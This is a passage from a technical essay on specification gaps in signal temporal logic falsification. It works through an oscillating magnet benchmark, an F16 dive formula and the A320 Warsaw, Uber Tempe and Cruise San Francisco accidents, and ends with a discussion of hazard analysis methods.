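A further difficulty is that trajectories in deployment may not resemble those used for calibration. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble the deployment ones. They calculate the weights using a limited sample of deployment trajectories, and estimate how common each kind of trajectory is from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The method assumes that the same trajectory would get the same label in both settings.

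A falsification campaign violates the condition that new traces resemble the calibration data. The falsifier chooses inputs based on earlier scores, so no fixed sample of deployment data represents them. A guarantee calibrated on normal driving therefore doesn't carry over to the traces that a falsifier finds.

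## Formulas that were tested and met while the system did the wrong thing

A formula mined from a faulty controller permits the fault, and a formula an engineer writes by hand can permit one too. The checks described so far may not reveal it. A campaign can produce the trigger, exercise every part of the formula and find no violation while the system does something nobody wanted.

According to Khandait and colleagues, the levitating magnet's position should stabilise after the reference changes, but the formula allows the magnet to leave the band around the reference repeatedly, as long as it returns within two seconds each time and stays there for one second.

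### A magnet that never settles

Suppose the reference stays at 2 for all 40 seconds, so the threshold is 0.065. The magnet sits 0.5 away from the reference for 1.9 seconds, comes back to within 0.01 of it for 1.05 seconds, and repeats this cycle until the simulation ends. (A real magnet would need a moment to move between the two heights. The argument only needs the error to be above the threshold for at most 1.9 seconds at a time and below it for at least 1.05.)

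| Seconds into the cycle | Error | Does the trigger hold? | Wait until the next full second of small error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 1.9 s | True |
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.9 s | True |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.1 s | True |
| 1.9 to 2.95 | 0.01 | No | Irrelevant | True |

Whenever the error is large, the magnet returns to the band within 1.9 seconds, inside the two-second deadline, and stays there for 1.05 seconds, slightly longer than the formula requires. When the error is small, the trigger is false. The implication therefore holds at every moment, and the trace satisfies the formula. Yet the magnet spends 64 per cent of its time outside the band and leaves it twelve times between second 1 and second 37.

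The robustness is 0.055, the same as for a magnet that settles with an error of 0.01 and never moves again. The size of the swing doesn't affect the robustness, because the score at each moment comes from the small error that follows.

The oscillating trace also does very well on the earlier checks. The trigger occurs repeatedly, and deleting either literal leaves a formula that the trace violates. The trace also meets both obligations for unique first cause coverage. It meets the harder one, for example, half a second after each return, when the error is small but the next full second of small error is 2.45 seconds away. A controller that settled quickly after a single step and stayed settled would get a lower coverage score.

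I derived this behavior from the formula, and nobody has reported a benchmark controller that shows it. The competition's formulas are meant for comparing search tools, and researchers lowered the error bound in one of them just so that searches could succeed. A gap in such a formula does no harm unless someone uses it as a real requirement.

The gap comes from the trigger. In words, the requirement starts from a change in the reference, but the formula starts from a large error, so every new departure gets a new two-second allowance. One repair is to require a small error from two seconds after each change in the reference until the next change. If *change* is an extra signal that is true at the instants when the reference jumps, the repaired formula is

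`G[1,38]( G[0,2] ¬change  →  F[2,2](error < threshold) )`

F[2,2] means "exactly two seconds later". If the reference stays still for two seconds, the error must be small at the end of that time. This requirement can first apply at second 3, so the magnet has about as long to settle at the start as under the original formula.

On the oscillating trace the reference never changes, so the repaired formula limits the error at every moment from second 3 onwards. At second 3 the magnet has just left the band after returning to it for the first time. The error is 0.5 and the robustness is 0.065 − 0.5 = −0.435, so the trace violates the formula at the first check. A run in which the reference jumps at second 10 and the error stays small from second 11 onwards still passes.

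The repaired formula would fail a controller that recovered well after a draught or a knock moved the magnet, and the original allowance would make sense in that case. Neither disturbance can happen in this benchmark, because the reference is the only input. The repaired formula can also pass vacuously if the reference changes at least once every two seconds. The competition's looser rules keep jumps at least three seconds apart, but they let the reference drift in between, so an engineer would have to decide whether drifting counts as a change. The repaired formula also doesn't limit overshoot, so the mutant that swung a whole unit past its target would still pass.

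### An aircraft still descending when the simulation ends

A formula can also stop too early. The competition has another formula for the magnet, for references close to 2. Its last clause keeps the position between 1.825 and 2.175 from second 2 to second 3, and nothing in it restricts the other 37 seconds of the run. (Oddly, its first clause requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 within a second, so a controller that moved smoothly to 2 would violate it.)

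The formula for the F16 model has the same weakness, with worse consequences if someone relied on it:

`G[0,15](altitude > 0)`

The simulation starts with the aircraft in a steep dive, its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and a controller has to pull it out without hitting the ground. The controller is a finite-state machine that switches between hand-written modes, so nothing in it is learned. The formula does catch real crashes, and random sampling found one in each of the ten runs, after 147 simulations on average.

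The runs that pass are harder to interpret. Suppose that at second 15 the aircraft is 60 metres up and still descending at 60 metres a second. It is one second from the ground, but the trace satisfies the formula with a robustness of 60. An aircraft that had safely levelled off at 60 metres would get the same score.

Running the simulation for 20 seconds would only move the problem to second 20. It is better to add a condition on how the run ends, such as

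`G[0,15](altitude > 0)  and  F[15,15](climb rate ≥ 0)`

The falling aircraft violates this formula. An aircraft that levels off at second 14 and dives again at second 16 still satisfies it. To rule that out, an engineer has to require the run to end in a state from which the controller reliably stays safe. Identifying those states requires knowledge of the aircraft that can't be gained by refining the formula.

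### The A320 landing at Warsaw

Both gaps are easy to fix once someone has noticed them. Accident investigations show similar gaps in systems that people were relying on. In each of the next three cases, software followed a rule that its designers had written or built in, and the result was not what they wanted. These cases are not failures of STL campaigns.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the rules for two of the aircraft's braking devices: ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft.

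- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or if the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.

The investigators call these "on ground" conditions. The conditions were presumably meant to stop either device from working in the air, where it could cause a crash.

The crew had been warned of windshear, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. They banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway. According to the recorders, the left gear touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later. Neither condition held during those nine seconds, and the crew could not override the lock-out. Once the left gear was down, the spoilers extended fully within about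 two seconds, and full reverse thrust followed about three seconds after that. By then too little runway remained, and the aircraft ran off it at 72 knots.

The rule "when the crew has selected the spoilers and the condition holds, extend them" was therefore triggered and obeyed, as was the rule against extending them at any other time. But the system would have failed a requirement that the spoilers extend soon after the aircraft reaches the runway, because they extended 11 seconds after first contact.

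A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. Once braking began, the aircraft decelerated at an average of 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed of 170 knots at first contact, and it had 2,030. The actual stopping distance would have been longer, because the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight at that speed.

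The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, since they could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the design of the braking systems and missing information in the operations manual as contributing factors. It also recommended looking into emergency use of the spoilers and reversers even when the conditions for deploying them are not met. Such an override would need care, because it could bring back the danger the conditions were meant to prevent.

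The braking logic was conventional, so anyone could read its rules. *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* expresses the crew manual's description of the braking systems in a formal notation, which Ladkin reports helps to identify ambiguities and incompleteness. Formalising a rule can therefore expose some gaps, but someone still has to consider the rule's purpose.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

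On 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. A human operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two relevant design decisions.

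The first concerned prediction. The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was usually to continue along it. The software assigned no such goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from her movement that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it also discarded the record of where the object had been.

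An earlier NTSB document, quoted in Fortune (2019), stated that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The final report is more precise. The system might have avoided a jaywalker it recognised at once, so it could have passed a test with an easily recognised pedestrian.

The other decision limited emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in deceleration. It then held back braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

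| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicted a path into the car's way |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Found an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Predicted a bicycle in the car's path and began to hold back braking |
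| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded the alert and began to slow gradually |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The software had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it followed the braking rule exactly. A formula stating this rule would have been triggered 1.2 seconds before impact, and the software's behavior would have satisfied it.

The rule did not require the car to slow down before hitting a person when a collision was unavoidable. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that the car would have hit her at about 18 mph if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in place, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay would not have been enough by itself.

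The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed the company's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. The crash isn't evidence about learned controllers in particular, because the braking rule was an explicit design decision and the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms.

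The omission is striking because people at the company knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians who crossed between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. After the crash, the company changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

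### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either moving the car out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case the software wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side and chose to pull over. The company says the car should have stayed where it was.

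Whether this run violates a formula depends on which signal the formula uses. The run satisfied "If the software reports a side impact of this kind, pull over" but violated "If a person is under the car, don't move." The software's classification is easy to find in a recording, but the person's true position has to come from another source. In a simulation, that position is available directly because the simulator places the pedestrian. Formulas for simulated tests should therefore use the simulator's data where possible, rather than the controller's estimates.

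*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote operator could assess the situation. One of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk.

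Before the first collision that Koopman describes, the pedestrian walked across the Cruise car's lane, and a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. The prediction was right, so a formula that only forbade hitting her in that lane would have been satisfied. But California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule, and points out that she could have run back across its path.

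NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated whether Cruise's cars showed "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". This phrase describes the missing requirement well, but someone would have to supply speeds and distances before a tool could test it.

Neither Cruise nor Koopman says whether the component that misclassified the impact was learned. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present the company as favorably as possible.

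### Looking for requirements that nobody wrote

Hazard analysis is the usual way to look for missing requirements. It starts from the harm that a system could do and works back to the actions that could cause it. One widely used method, system-theoretic process analysis, takes each action that a controller can command and asks what would happen in four cases:

1. The controller doesn't command the action when it is needed.
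2. It commands the action when this is harmful.
3. It commands the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

In each of the three accidents, the rule guarded against one hazard and left the opposite one open.

| System | Hazard that the rule addressed | Hazard that it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | Spoilers or reversers working in the air | Both arriving too late on the runway |
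| Uber test car | Violent braking after a false alarm | Too little braking before a real collision |
| Cruise car | A stopped car in the way of traffic | A car that moves with a person underneath |

If the designers had gone through all four cases for each action, they would at least have seen the right-hand column. For the magnet, the fourth case leads directly to the oscillation, because the formula requires the magnet to stay near the reference for only one second.

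Hazard analysis used to concentrate on components that break. Koopman notes that the investigation of the Cruise crash identified no hardware or software failure, and concludes that safety work also has to cover what he calls "functional insufficiencies". The term comes from ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed. It distinguishes an insufficient specification, which is incomplete or wrong, from insufficient performance, such as a camera that doesn't work well enough in the dark. The Uber braking rule was an insufficient specification, while the repeated misclassification of the pedestrian was mostly insufficient performance.

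The standard also divides driving scenarios into known and unknown ones, and into hazardous and harmless ones. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the design or restrict the system's use, then test the result. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios on the road and in simulation until they have grounds to believe the remaining risk is acceptably low. Falsification is most useful for the known scenarios, because engineers have to describe a hazard before they can write a formula that rules it out.

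These cases provide little direct evidence of how well such methods work. The NTSB partly blamed the Tempe crash on poor risk assessment, but that is a judgement about one company and doesn't measure how well a method works. Accident reports are also a biased sample because they leave out cases where a hazard analysis found a missing requirement in time to prevent an accident.

The Tempe crash suggests that some missing requirements are easy to find. The operators' training already covered jaywalkers, so a systematic analysis would only have had to add that hazard to the software's requirements.

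The Cruise crash was a harder case. Koopman reports that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. But the people who carry out a safety analysis may reject a scenario for the same reason the designers did.

Ordinary driving is unlikely to fill this gap. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such events occur at random, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of meeting one. Cruise made its estimate only after the crash had revealed the hazard. It spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating similar situations.

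For smaller systems, there are ways to find missing requirements with less work. A surviving mutant can reveal behaviour that no formula restricts, and anyone who plotted the magnet's position would see the oscillation within the first ten seconds. Neither method would probably have led anyone to consider the case of a person trapped under a car.
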